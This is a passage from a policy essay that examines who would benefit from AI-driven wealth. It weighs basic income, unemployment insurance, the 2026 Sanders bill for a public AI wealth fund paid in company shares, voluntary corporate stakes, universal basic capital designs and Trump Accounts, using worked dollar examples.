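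Some left-wing republicans go further. According to Kandiyali, the political theorist Alex Gourevitch argues that capitalists dominate workers by intentionally maintaining a property system that leaves workers no choice but to work for one of them. William Clare Roberts, another political theorist, argues that the market dominates everyone, capitalists included, through the combined decisions of many buyers and sellers.

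Kandiyali finds Gourevitch's argument possible but laborious, and he rejects Roberts's because countless strangers who have never met do not have a common will. He thinks socialists would do better to use the ordinary idea of freedom as non-interference. He argues that human beings created the property system and enforce it by coercion, and that it leaves workers without a reasonable alternative to taking a job. This is enough to show that the system restricts workers' freedom, without identifying anyone who dominates them. The argument also has the advantage of using the idea of freedom that defenders of capitalism usually appeal to.

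This seems right about the casino state. The student objects to having no alternative, and that complaint would be just as serious if the owners never acted together and had no discretion over wages. The idea of domination is more useful for understanding an employer's power over its current employees.

Software can make that power harder to see. An app may assign the driver's parcels, time his deliveries and reduce his shifts without any manager speaking to him. O'Shea argues that managers are still in charge, because they can change the algorithm and look through the data it collects. On this account, the company dominates the driver, using the app as one of its tools.

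### What does it cost to leave a job?

An employer's power over a worker depends on what the worker would lose by leaving. Many republican theorists assume that a basic income high enough to prevent poverty would make this loss small. Drugge disagrees, because people judge a loss against what they have now. Workers have mortgages and other bills to match their current pay, and psychological research has found that people are especially averse to losses.

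Drugge therefore compares basic income with unemployment insurance. In 2022 a single Danish worker without children who had earned two-thirds of the average wage could expect insurance to replace 78% of their net income. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 65%. No plausible basic income would replace close to 78% of net income for someone on roughly median pay. But insurance has conditions, and people cannot always be sure they will qualify.

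Suppose the driver has $3,000 a month after tax. In the last row of the table, a basic income of $1,200 replaces unemployment insurance, and taxes rise so that he still has $3,000 in total while he is working.

| | While working | After losing the job | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance pays 65% | $3,000 | $1,950 | $1,050 |
| Insurance claim fails | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Basic income instead | $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,800 |

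Leaving costs him more under the basic income if he is sure his insurance claim will succeed, but his expected loss is smaller under the basic income if he thinks the claim has more than about a 38% chance of failing. A family that could not get through a month with no income might prefer the basic income even if that chance were much lower.

Drugge draws out three trade-offs from replacing insurance with a basic income:

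- People would depend less on the officials who decide claims, but many workers would become more vulnerable to their employers.
- Part-time and gig workers whom insurance often excludes would gain, while workers with good insurance would lose.
- Basic income could let people stop working altogether, whereas insurance supports them only until they find another job.

A modest basic income alongside generous insurance would avoid some of these losses, provided the government did not pay for one by cutting the other. Drugge explains what makes leaving a job costly, but the argument is theoretical and does not measure how much power employers gain as a result. A later section describes the results of cash trials, which bear on that question.

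Other losses may matter as much as lost income. Drugge discusses an objection by Simon Birnbaum and Jurgen De Wispelaere that workers also fear losing status, pension rights and, in some countries, health insurance. The political theorist Stuart White has replied that governments could provide health insurance separately from jobs. That would solve the insurance problem, but governments cannot so easily replace the status a job gives.

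### Is basic income enough?

Republicans disagree about how far ownership has to change. Kandiyali distinguishes centrists, who think private ownership can be compatible with non-domination if the state redistributes enough, from left republicans, who think non-domination requires collective ownership. Pettit is the leading centrist. In a passage that Neves and Merrill quote, he supports a legal right to a basic income so that people "would not have to beg the favour of the powerful".

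Property-owning democracy is a position between basic income and collective ownership. Capital stays private, but nearly everyone owns a substantial amount of it. The British economist James Meade developed the idea in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), partly because he feared that automation would send most of what the economy produced to a small number of owners. He proposed to tax gifts and inheritances according to how much each recipient had already been given, and to help people with little wealth build more. People would then live partly on wages and partly on income from property. He also thought the state could own some of the capital and use its returns to pay a social dividend.

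Rawls took up Meade's idea of a property-owning democracy, which spreads capital and education from the start. A welfare state, by contrast, can leave nearly all capital with a few people and top up low incomes afterwards. In a passage O'Shea quotes, Rawls says the purpose of a property-owning democracy is to prevent a small part of society from controlling the economy and, indirectly, politics. Of the current AI proposals, universal basic capital is the closest to this idea.

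O'Shea, a left republican, has two objections to it. First, small shareholders receive dividends but have little control over their working lives, so their employers can still dominate them. Second, firms fail, and workers who own part of their own firm could lose their savings and their job together. The second objection is much weaker against a fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies, but the first is even stronger, because each person's vote in any one company would be tiny.

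His alternative is public ownership of productive property. Workers would manage their own workplaces within limits that citizens set democratically, and everyone would receive an unconditional basic income and basic services such as housing. He considers labour law insufficient because it lets managers set the pace of work, change people's duties and take away their shifts, and because workers often cannot enforce the rights they have.

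Public ownership would not automatically end domination either. Bryan notes in *The Material Conditions of Non-Domination* that even a cooperative can dominate its members if they need the others' consent to leave or cannot take their capital with them. Widerquist presents unconditional income as a challenge to the left as well, asking egalitarians in one chapter title why they want to be "the Boss of the Poor". A public owner that made everyone work for their living would face the same complaint as the casinos. O'Shea's plan avoids this by making the income unconditional.

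Bryan does not choose one system but sets out three tests that any system of property should pass:

- **Economic independence.** Everyone has secure access to the resources they need to avoid depending on another's arbitrary power. This includes education, banking and the courts as well as a minimum income.
- **Limits on inequality.** Either wealth is not so unequal that the rich can dominate the poor, or other institutions prevent them from doing so. Beyond some point inequality may overwhelm even well-designed institutions.
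- **The common good.** The rules serve interests that all citizens share and do not secure one person's freedom by subjecting another to domination.

The tests don't require private ownership of the means of production. Bryan points out that people without a car can be independent if there are good buses and trains. Socialist systems can therefore pass the tests, and so can some capitalist ones. But the tests rule out a monopoly on a scarce resource that people need. If compute became such a resource and one company owned nearly all of it, the system would fail the tests, even if every citizen received a basic income.

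Jubb (2008), in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power*, likewise argues that a basic income could be necessary for republican freedom at work and still leave people open to subordination elsewhere in life. Basic income therefore looks like part of a solution, and centrists and the left mostly disagree about what to add to it. The case for collective ownership rests largely on managers' power over workers, so it would be much weaker if there were hardly any workers.

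### When nobody wants the work

O'Shea expects paid work to last for decades even under the most extreme forecasts of automation, so these questions about employers will not disappear soon. But the power to say no becomes less useful as AI improves, because a worker's refusal gives her leverage only if the other side loses something by it. Once AI can prepare a set of accounts for $2 of compute, a client loses almost nothing if the bookkeeper refuses to do them.

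A basic income would still let her turn down work she disliked. If it were paid to her rather than to the household, it would also make her less dependent on the driver, which could matter if his job outlasted hers by many years. O'Shea describes a housewife whose husband decides each month whether to give her any housekeeping money, and so dominates her even in the months when he does.

If the driver's job went too, the family would depend on someone to pay them instead of on an owner's permission to work. Unemployment insurance would be little help, since it is meant to support people until their next job. The state is the natural payer, but the family could not leave it for a competitor as the driver could leave a parcel firm. Pettit warns that any state able to protect its citizens from one another is probably powerful enough to dominate them itself. According to Drugge, some republicans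 would write the basic income into the constitution so that a new majority could not easily cut it. A later section covers whether states would keep paying people whose work they no longer needed.

The family would also depend on their suppliers. With many competing suppliers, they could spend their $3,000 a month elsewhere if one refused to serve them. But if a single company ran the AI systems that produced most goods, it could take back much of the payment by raising prices, or cut the family off for breaking its terms of service.

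Shares in their own names would protect the family from an official who wanted to stop a monthly payment, as long as the courts upheld their property rights. But the shares would not guarantee dividends or require the company to sell the family anything.

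## Could a public fund own part of the AI companies and pay everyone a dividend?

If a public wealth fund held AI shares and paid a social dividend, the Ohio household would not have to buy anything, and each member would receive the same dividend as the richest person in the country. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman all supported some version of the idea. They disagreed about how much of each company the public should own, whether the public's stake should carry votes, and whether companies could refuse to take part.

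### How a fund could get its shares

The simplest way for a public fund to own part of the AI companies is to buy shares. Norway set up a fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue, and the fund now holds well over $2 trillion, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. The United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow the money. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4% interest and the shares returned 7%, the fund would gain $30 billion a year, or about $88 for each of 340 million people. If the shares fell by a quarter instead, the fund would lose $250 billion, or about $735 per person.

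A government can also ask for shares in return for money it has already promised. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of unpaid grants to the chipmaker Intel into a tenth of the company, with no board seats or votes. It paid $20.47 a share, and the price later reached about $120, according to betterthanrandom's *Wind of change*. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* counts more than a dozen companies in which the administration has taken stakes, some by converting loans and some under laws on defence production and chip manufacturing. These deals worked because the companies wanted something from the government, such as a grant, a loan or approval for a merger.

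Companies could also donate shares. That would cost taxpayers nothing, but the donors would decide how much to give and could attach conditions.

The last option is a levy paid in stock. If a company has 100 shares, for example, the law could require it to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The company pays no cash, so it can meet the levy even if it has never made a profit. Its existing owners keep their 100 shares, but those shares now represent half of the company instead of all of it.

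### The levy in the Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would impose a levy of this kind. The levy would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Because gross receipts are counted before costs, losses would not exempt a company. Nvidia would owe the levy for its chips and Anthropic for its models, but a bank that only uses AI would not. For model developers and sellers, the bill covers models whose training took at least 10^25 calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust as training methods improved.

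A company over the threshold would issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of its equity. A company that issued too few shares would owe enough additional shares to raise the Treasury's stake to 60%. The threshold is abrupt, since a company with $199 million in receipts would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe half its equity.

The new shares would have to match the existing ones class by class. At Anthropic, a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. On a plain reading, Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share to the Treasury, along with as many Class T shares as its trust now holds. If so, the founders would have to share their special voting power with the Treasury, which they could avoid if the public received only ordinary Class A shares.

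The bill also taxes later share issues, although Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax. If a company gave its engineers 100 new shares, it would owe another 100 to the fund. Without this rule, the public's half would shrink whenever a company issued shares to raise money or pay staff. The rule would also make new investment more expensive, as a later example shows.

The bill would make companies separate AI from their other businesses within 90 days, so that the public would own half of the AI business but no share of unrelated ones, such as a grocery chain. After that, an AI company could not run a non-AI business, lend to one, or share directors with one, and no company with other lines of business could own it. Google would have to split off its AI operations, and Amazon could not keep its 14.6% of Anthropic while remaining a retailer. But many AI systems run inside products such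 as search engines and office software, and 90 days is very little time to decide which engineers, data centres and patents belong on each side.

### Who would vote the shares?

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. Its members would be a chair, a vice-chair, a representative of labour, a representative of public safety or national security, and experts in fund management, AI and privacy. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

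Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Senate majority leader would supply the candidates for four of the seven commissioners, and the speaker of the House would supply those for the other three. The bill's official summary describes a bipartisan list of candidates from Congress, but the two leaders would have to consult senior members of both parties on only five of the seats, which exclude the chair and vice-chair. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. A party that held the White House and both chambers could therefore choose every commissioner, though at least three would have to come from outside the party.

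The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed. It would manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals do not include maximizing the public's dividend. The directors it elected could pursue these goals even where they conflicted with the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

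Half of the votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one against united opposition. This suits Sanders, who wants the public to be able to stop decisions that could cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. But another clause forbids the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate how competing companies behave. That would make it hard to slow the industry as a whole, which Sanders has also said the public should be able to do. If the commission made Anthropic delay a model while OpenAI went ahead, Anthropic would only lose customers to OpenAI. If it made both delay, the companies could argue that it had broken the law.

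### What would each person receive?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases the fund's $7 trillion value on June 2026 valuations. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, less administrative costs. Before those costs, that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 a year for each of 340 million people. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) overstates the payment by a factor of about twelve.

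The Ohio household would receive about $3,090 a year, which would help with the mortgage but not replace the bookkeeper's salary. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so the whole payout would equal about 3% of their earnings.

The levy would still change who receives income from AI. In the town of 100 households described earlier, the richest household receives $54 of every $100 that shares pay out, and each of the poorest fifty receives 2 cents. If a public fund owned half of the shares and paid its income out equally, the richest household would receive $27.50, each of the poorest fifty would receive 51 cents, and only the richest ten would receive less than before.

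Share prices would affect the payment almost at once, because the bill uses the average of the fund's month-end values over a single fiscal year. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. If the whole fund had fallen as far and stayed there, the payment would drop to about $780, since the federal fiscal year begins in October and nearly the whole fall would count in that year's average. If the bill used a five-year average and the fund had been worth $7 trillion in the other four years, the payment would be about $980.

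The table compares these sums with what smaller public stakes would pay, assuming every fund paid out 5% a year and had no costs. Its $850 billion valuation of OpenAI comes from *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

| Public stake | Average value of fund | Payout per person | Payout to the Ohio household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies covered by the bill | $7 trillion | $1,029 | $3,088 |
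| The same, after prices fall by a quarter | $5.3 trillion | $782 | $2,346 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $103 | $309 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.5 billion | $6 | $19 |

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, which would hurt everyone who had come to rely on the payment.

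### Where would the cash come from?

A fund worth $7 trillion does not have $350 billion in cash to spend each year. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call read this as a ban on all sales, which goes somewhat further than the text. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

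Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Anthropic plans to pay no dividends. Nvidia, one of the most profitable of the companies, returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter. If it did that every quarter, and paid it all as dividends instead of buying back shares, the fund's half would be about $56 billion a year, or $165 a person.

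The commission could use its votes to press for dividends, but the money would come out of research, data centres or wages. It could sell shares, which would gradually reduce the public's stake and voting power. Or the payments could start much lower than $1,000 and grow with the companies' profits. The last option seems most likely, because the 5% is only a limit on what Congress may spend. Congress would have to vote for the money each year, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

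### What OpenAI and Trump proposed

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a policy document, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, including people with no money in financial markets, a stake in AI-driven growth. According to PYMNTS, it could distribute money directly to the public, much as Alaska does with its oil revenue.

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman had been privately discussing a government stake with the administration before Sanders announced his plan. In early June, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that he wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50%. On June 5 Trump told reporters that a public stake "almost becomes a partnership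 with the American public".

In Trump's version, companies would give up shares voluntarily. Industry sources told Fortune that the stakes might be between 1% and 5% (*Should Americans get an equity stake in AI*, 2026). On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta do the same.

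Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, the payment would be about $100 a person. A voluntary fund would also give the public much less control, because five per cent of the votes would rarely decide anything and the government might receive no votes, as with Intel.

Anthropic had already listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could finance a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentioned accounts that would give people capital of their own. But the company stayed out of the negotiations over government stakes, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic therefore seems to have supported sharing AI's wealth with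 the public without committing to hand over its own shares.

Vice President JD Vance was sympathetic to the idea of a fund. According to DigitalToday, he said that Trump liked the idea and that taxation alone would not spread the wealth. Webull's *JD Vance Says AI Could Create Massive Wealth* reported that in a July post about his appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, Vance called for a "middle way" that would give workers a say. He did not say whether that meant votes in AI companies.

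Other Republicans were hostile. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Senators Cynthia Lummis and John Kennedy were also sceptical.

### What came of the plans, and what the public thought

In mid-August 2026 BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed Sanders as the bill's only sponsor. The Senate had sent the bill to its Finance Committee the day he introduced it and had taken no further action. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

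According to reports from June and July, the voluntary plans had not gone beyond talks, with no agreed percentage and no transfer of shares. No AI developer, including OpenAI, is known to have handed over a stake since.

Voters were more enthusiastic than Congress. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults in June, and 69% supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reported that support fell only to 64% when the question named Sanders as the plan's backer.

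Another Verasight poll, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), suggests that this support is less firm than it looks. The July survey let 1,000 adults choose as many as they liked from seven ideas for AI policy. Only 39.9% chose the most popular idea, which was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend. The two results are not directly comparable because the polls asked about different policies. Still, many people will agree to a plan that a pollster describes but would not ask for it themselves. Neither poll measures how people would feel after months of hearing from opponents that the levy would hurt their pensions.

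### Does a public stake discourage investment?

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have argued that public equity stakes can raise revenue without distorting investment, because a part-owner shares a project's costs as well as its returns. Suppose a company can spend $100 million of its own cash on a data centre that will bring in $110 million. A 20% tax on receipts would take $22 million and leave $88 million, so the company would not build. If the government owned half of the company instead, private owners would in effect pay $50 million and receive $55 million. They would still earn 10%, so the company would still build.

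This argument works well for a stake the government already holds, but the effect of acquiring one depends on how the government does it. If it buys shares at the market price, investors lose nothing. If it takes them through an unexpected levy that nobody thinks it will repeat, the owners are poorer, but they cannot undo past investments, and their reasons for making new ones are unchanged.

Investors would expect the Sanders levy, because it would also apply to future companies as soon as they passed the threshold. For example, investors might consider putting $100 million into a start-up that they expect to be worth $160 million once it has grown. If they know that the fund will then take half, they can expect only $80 million, so they will keep their money or invest it in something else.

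The rule on later share issues discourages investment in companies that have already given the fund its shares. Suppose such a company is worth $100 million and has 100 shares, half of them owned by the fund. It wants to raise $20 million for a new project by selling shares, and for every share it sells, it must give the fund another for free. If the project is worth exactly the $20 million it costs, the company has to sell 25 new shares at $800,000 each and give the fund another 25. The original private owners' 50 shares fall in value from $50 million to $40 million, and the fund gains the $10 million difference. The private owners break even only if the project is worth $40 million, twice its cost.

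Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting profits, as Nvidia could easily do. Young AI developers, which depend on selling shares, would have more trouble. The fund could remove most of the problem by paying the same price as other investors for its half of later share issues. That would preserve the public's 50% and share the cost of new projects fairly, but it would leave less cash for dividends.

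Investors would also worry about a second levy, because no Congress can stop a later one from taking more. If they thought there was a 20% chance that a future government would take half of what they had left, they would value their shares about 10% lower. A voluntary donation would worry them less, though companies might reasonably wonder what would happen if they refused.

Korinek and Lockwood's argument therefore supports a public stake more strongly than it supports this way of acquiring one. It also leaves out the effort of founders and staff. The government shares the cost of a data centre, but founders and staff still bear all the strain of working nights, so halving the reward for that work could discourage it.

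### Could the courts or the companies defeat it?

The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If this rule applied to the levy, the government would have to pay the full value of the shares, and the levy would raise nothing. Courts do not normally treat taxes as takings, and Sanders calls his levy an excise tax, a tax on an activity. But in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. Shareholders could argue that a levy paid in shares is more like that requirement than an ordinary tax.

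The government's best reply is that the bill takes no existing shares, but requires companies to issue new ones, which dilute the old. It is hard to predict whether judges would accept this, because American tax law has no close precedent for a levy on half of a company's equity. A fund that bought its shares or accepted donations would avoid the problem.

Companies might also leave. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies offshore and put those that stayed at a disadvantage. The bill would still treat a company as American if it moved its legal home abroad but kept the same majority of shareholders, or kept its management and a quarter of its staff, assets or income in the United States. Data centres are also slow and expensive to move. The greater risk is that founders would start the next Anthropic in London or Toronto, where an American levy would be much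 harder to enforce.

Another weakness of the Sanders fund is that it would hold only companies that depend on AI. Norway does nearly the opposite with its oil money, investing it in thousands of companies around the world so that the country depends less on oil. The Sanders fund could diversify by selling some of its AI shares and buying shares in other kinds of companies, but the public would then have fewer votes in the AI companies.

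A fund of AI shares does have one advantage for a household that lives on wages. It should do best if AI succeeds, which is also when the bookkeeper is most likely to lose her job. If AI disappoints, the fund will shrink, but she will probably still be working. But if AI took her job while competition from open-weight models kept the companies' profits low, the household would lose both her salary and much of its dividend.

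### Can the state regulate companies it partly owns?

Once the government owns AI shares, any rule that reduces the companies' profits also reduces public income. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) noted that even 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute adds that the government also buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can prosecute them.

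Suppose a safety rule would reduce the value of AI companies by $100 billion. A fund with half of the shares would lose $50 billion, and its annual payout would fall by about $7 a person. A fund with 5% would lose $5 billion, and its payout would fall by less than a dollar a person. A larger stake gives officials more reason to regulate the companies leniently, but even if the fund owned half of the shares, each citizen's loss would be small compared with the harm a serious accident could do.

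The government already has a similar interest because it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. A fund would increase that interest and concentrate it in a few companies whose share prices everyone could follow. Voters who received an AI dividend might also oppose rules that threatened it. Prospect cites Norway, which has made progress on environmental sustainability but still licenses oil and gas exploration in the Arctic. The article also suggests that Altman might consider 5% of OpenAI a bargain if it bought protection from regulation or a ban on Chinese competitors.

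Sanders's answer is to regulate through ownership. His commissioners would have votes and a legal duty to promote public safety, so they could block a dangerous product before a regulator had written a rule against it. Ownership without votes, as at Intel, gives the public no such power but leaves the financial temptation in place. On safety grounds alone, a small donated stake looks like the worst option, because it would give the public a reason to protect the companies and almost no ability to direct them.

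But votes can be misused. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that a government presence in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. A president's allies on the commission could press a company to build data centres in swing states, or to make its chatbot more favourable to the president. To limit this, the bill would bar commissioners from owning shares in AI companies or working for one for five years after leaving. They would also have to publish their votes every quarter, but those records would not show pressure applied in private.

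The bill would also place the commission inside the Treasury Department, which would collect the levy, write the rules for it and estimate the value of shares that do not trade publicly. A more independent design could put the fund outside any department and give it a duty to pay citizens, while a separate regulator handled safety. Politicians would then find it harder to use the fund against companies, but citizens would give up the control over AI that Sanders considers the main reason to own the shares.

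## Could every person hold AI shares of their own?

A public fund leaves the shares with its managers, and politicians decide what to pay out. Universal basic capital would instead put shares in the names of the Ohio household's members. The results would depend on which shares people received, whether they could sell them, and what people born later would get.

### Choices in the design

A scheme could give people shares in AI companies or in a broad index fund, which holds shares in hundreds of companies in proportion to their market value. Korinek and Lockwood define universal basic capital as a wide distribution of shares in AI companies. According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood see it partly as insurance, since nobody knows how AI will develop.

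The profits from AI may not go to AI companies. If competition from open weights keeps the price of AI services close to the cost of compute, the savings go to the firms that use those services, or to the firms' customers. A broad stock index would capture some of the firms' gain, while AI shares would capture almost none. However, an index of listed companies leaves out private ones such as OpenAI.

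Votes are harder to share out usefully than income. Each person's vote would carry so little weight that most people would leave the voting to whoever managed their account. A few managers would then have much the same power as the commission in the Sanders bill, although people might be able to move their accounts to another manager.

A government could also make one large grant or many small ones. A single grant is simpler, but children born afterwards get nothing unless they inherit. Giving migrants full holdings on arrival would be expensive and unpopular, while limiting the scheme to citizens could leave long-settled residents with no capital in an economy that no longer paid them wages. One compromise would be to give newcomers a twentieth of a full holding for each year they lived in the country.

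Some versions would not give shares to everyone. Huang and Manning suggest that a trucking company could hand over equity in return for permission to run driverless vehicles, and that the drivers it replaced could receive some of the shares. This might help delivery drivers, but it would not help people in other jobs, such as bookkeepers.

### Roemer's coupons

The economist John Roemer worked out an unusually complete design in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every citizen would receive the same number of coupons on reaching adulthood. Only coupons could buy shares in large companies, usually through mutual funds. Citizens would collect dividends in ordinary money and could swap one fund for another, but they could not sell their shares or coupons for cash. When they died, their holdings would return to the state.

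A billionaire could therefore buy no more shares than the bookkeeper. Share prices, in coupons, would still rise and fall, so investors could see which companies were doing badly. Roemer also expected politics to improve. A person who owns a tenth of a polluting company can gain a great deal by lobbying against pollution rules, whereas someone with an equal share of everything would gain a few dollars and breathe the polluted air.

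### Altman's two plans

Sam Altman proposed something closer to a yearly grant in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. A national fund would distribute the shares and cash to every citizen over 18.

Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed both would double within ten years. A 2.5% tax on $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion. He also assumed the tax would reduce values by 15%, which leaves $3.4 trillion, or roughly $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults. Companies would provide about $8,500 of that in shares.

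Owners who lose 2.5% of their stake to a tax every year, and buy none of it back, have lost half after about 28 years, the same share that the 50% levy in the Sanders bill would take. The main difference is that investors would expect the annual tax, so it would affect new investment for as long as it lasted. An investor who expected a 7% return would be left with about 4.3% after the tax.

By 2026 Altman had moved from cash payments towards collective ownership, as OpenAI's plans for a public wealth fund and a 5% government stake showed. His 2021 plan already relied heavily on shares, so the bigger change was in who would hold them. In 2021 he wanted to put them in people's own accounts.

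### Ownership before redistribution

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, has promoted universal basic capital more persistently than almost anyone. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue that a basic income only shares out money after the owners have made it, so it leaves the cause of inequality in place. They would rather build up poorer people's assets beforehand, which they call pre-distribution. They also think basic income divides society into givers and takers, while shares give everyone a reason to want the economy to grow.

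Their first argument is too strong. If a family's fortune grows by 8% a year and the government takes 30% of the return to pay for a basic income, the fortune grows by 5.6% instead. The tax slows the concentration of wealth even though nobody else receives a share.

The two policies can pay people the same amount. If companies earn $100 for every 100 citizens, a 30% tax shared equally gives each citizen 30 cents, and so does an equal distribution of 30% of the shares. Growiec and colleagues reach the same result in their model, provided the basic income rises in line with income from capital. They expect that link to be hard to maintain, because owners would lobby for slower increases and try to hide income or move it abroad, though they call this prediction about owners' behaviour speculative. Shares need no such link, since their value grows with the companies.

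Existing schemes show how hard it is to include people without wages. Berggruen and Gardels praise Australia's compulsory pension savings, which began in 1992 and have grown to nearly $4.2 trillion, more than the country's annual output. But employers pay into these accounts as a percentage of wages, so someone who never found a job would have little or nothing. Voluntary saving has a similar weakness. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 saved, and conclude that governments would have to put in the first money.

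Growiec and colleagues describe one way to get that money, a plan by Garman (2025). Large companies would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. To stop companies from avoiding the charge by moving abroad, a country could base each contribution on the company's sales there. If the rate were 10%, a company worth $1 trillion that made 40% of its sales in the United States would owe shares worth $40 billion, whether its head office was in San Francisco or Toronto. It could avoid the charge only by giving up its American customers. The government would still need a way to collect shares from a foreign company.

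### Trump Accounts

The closest thing the United States has to universal basic capital is the Trump Account, an investment account for children that Congress created in July 2025. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one. According to the IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025), the federal government will deposit $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 through 2028 whose parent applies.

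Families, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, and governments and charities can add any amount. The money must normally go into low-cost funds that track a broad index of mainly American companies. The law excludes indexes of a single industry or sector, as the IRS noted in later rules, so parents cannot choose a fund that holds only AI companies.

Nobody can withdraw money until January of the year the child turns 18. After that the account works like an ordinary American retirement account. The owner pays income tax on most of what she takes out. If she is under 59½, she also pays an extra 10%, with exceptions for purposes such as university or a first home.

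At first parents had to sign up. By July 30, 2026 the Treasury had processed about 5.6 million applications, although some 73.4 million children were eligible, and officials expected enrolment to stall at around half. The Treasury therefore began opening accounts automatically from October (Almazora, 2026, *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts*). It pools the money in a single trust and manages each child's share until a parent claims it. Parents still have to apply for the $1,000 and claim the account before they or their employers can add anything.

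The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) reported on December 1 that the accounts had passed $9 billion. Friends and family had contributed a little over $1 billion of that, according to Revell's *Trump Accounts explained* (2026). Much of the rest comes from the federal payments and a $6.25 billion pledge from the computer executive Michael Dell and his wife, Susan. They are giving $250 each to 25 million children aged 10 and under who were born too early for the $1,000 federal payment and live in areas where the median income is below $150,000.

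### What the SpaceX gift is worth

On July 2, 2026, two days before Trump Accounts opened for deposits, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) announced a way to donate large gifts of publicly traded shares to them. Donors can choose which children benefit by birth year and location, as long as each group has at least 5,000 children. Donated shares must stay in the account for five years or until the childhood period ends, whichever comes first.

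This route lets children hold shares in a single company, which their parents could not buy for them in these accounts. In November SpaceX, only part of whose business is AI, said it would give one new share to every active account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match it with one of his own. The two shares were worth about $255 at that day's closing price of $127.44, or almost $18 billion across nearly 70 million accounts, according to *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026).

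Existing shareholders pay for the company's half, worth about $8.9 billion, because the new shares dilute theirs. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so he bears about $4 billion of that cost and the other shareholders bear about $4.9 billion.

If every account qualified, American children would together own about 1% of SpaceX. They would have only about 0.2% of the votes, because the donated shares carry one vote each and shares of another class carry ten. Musk would still control about 82%.

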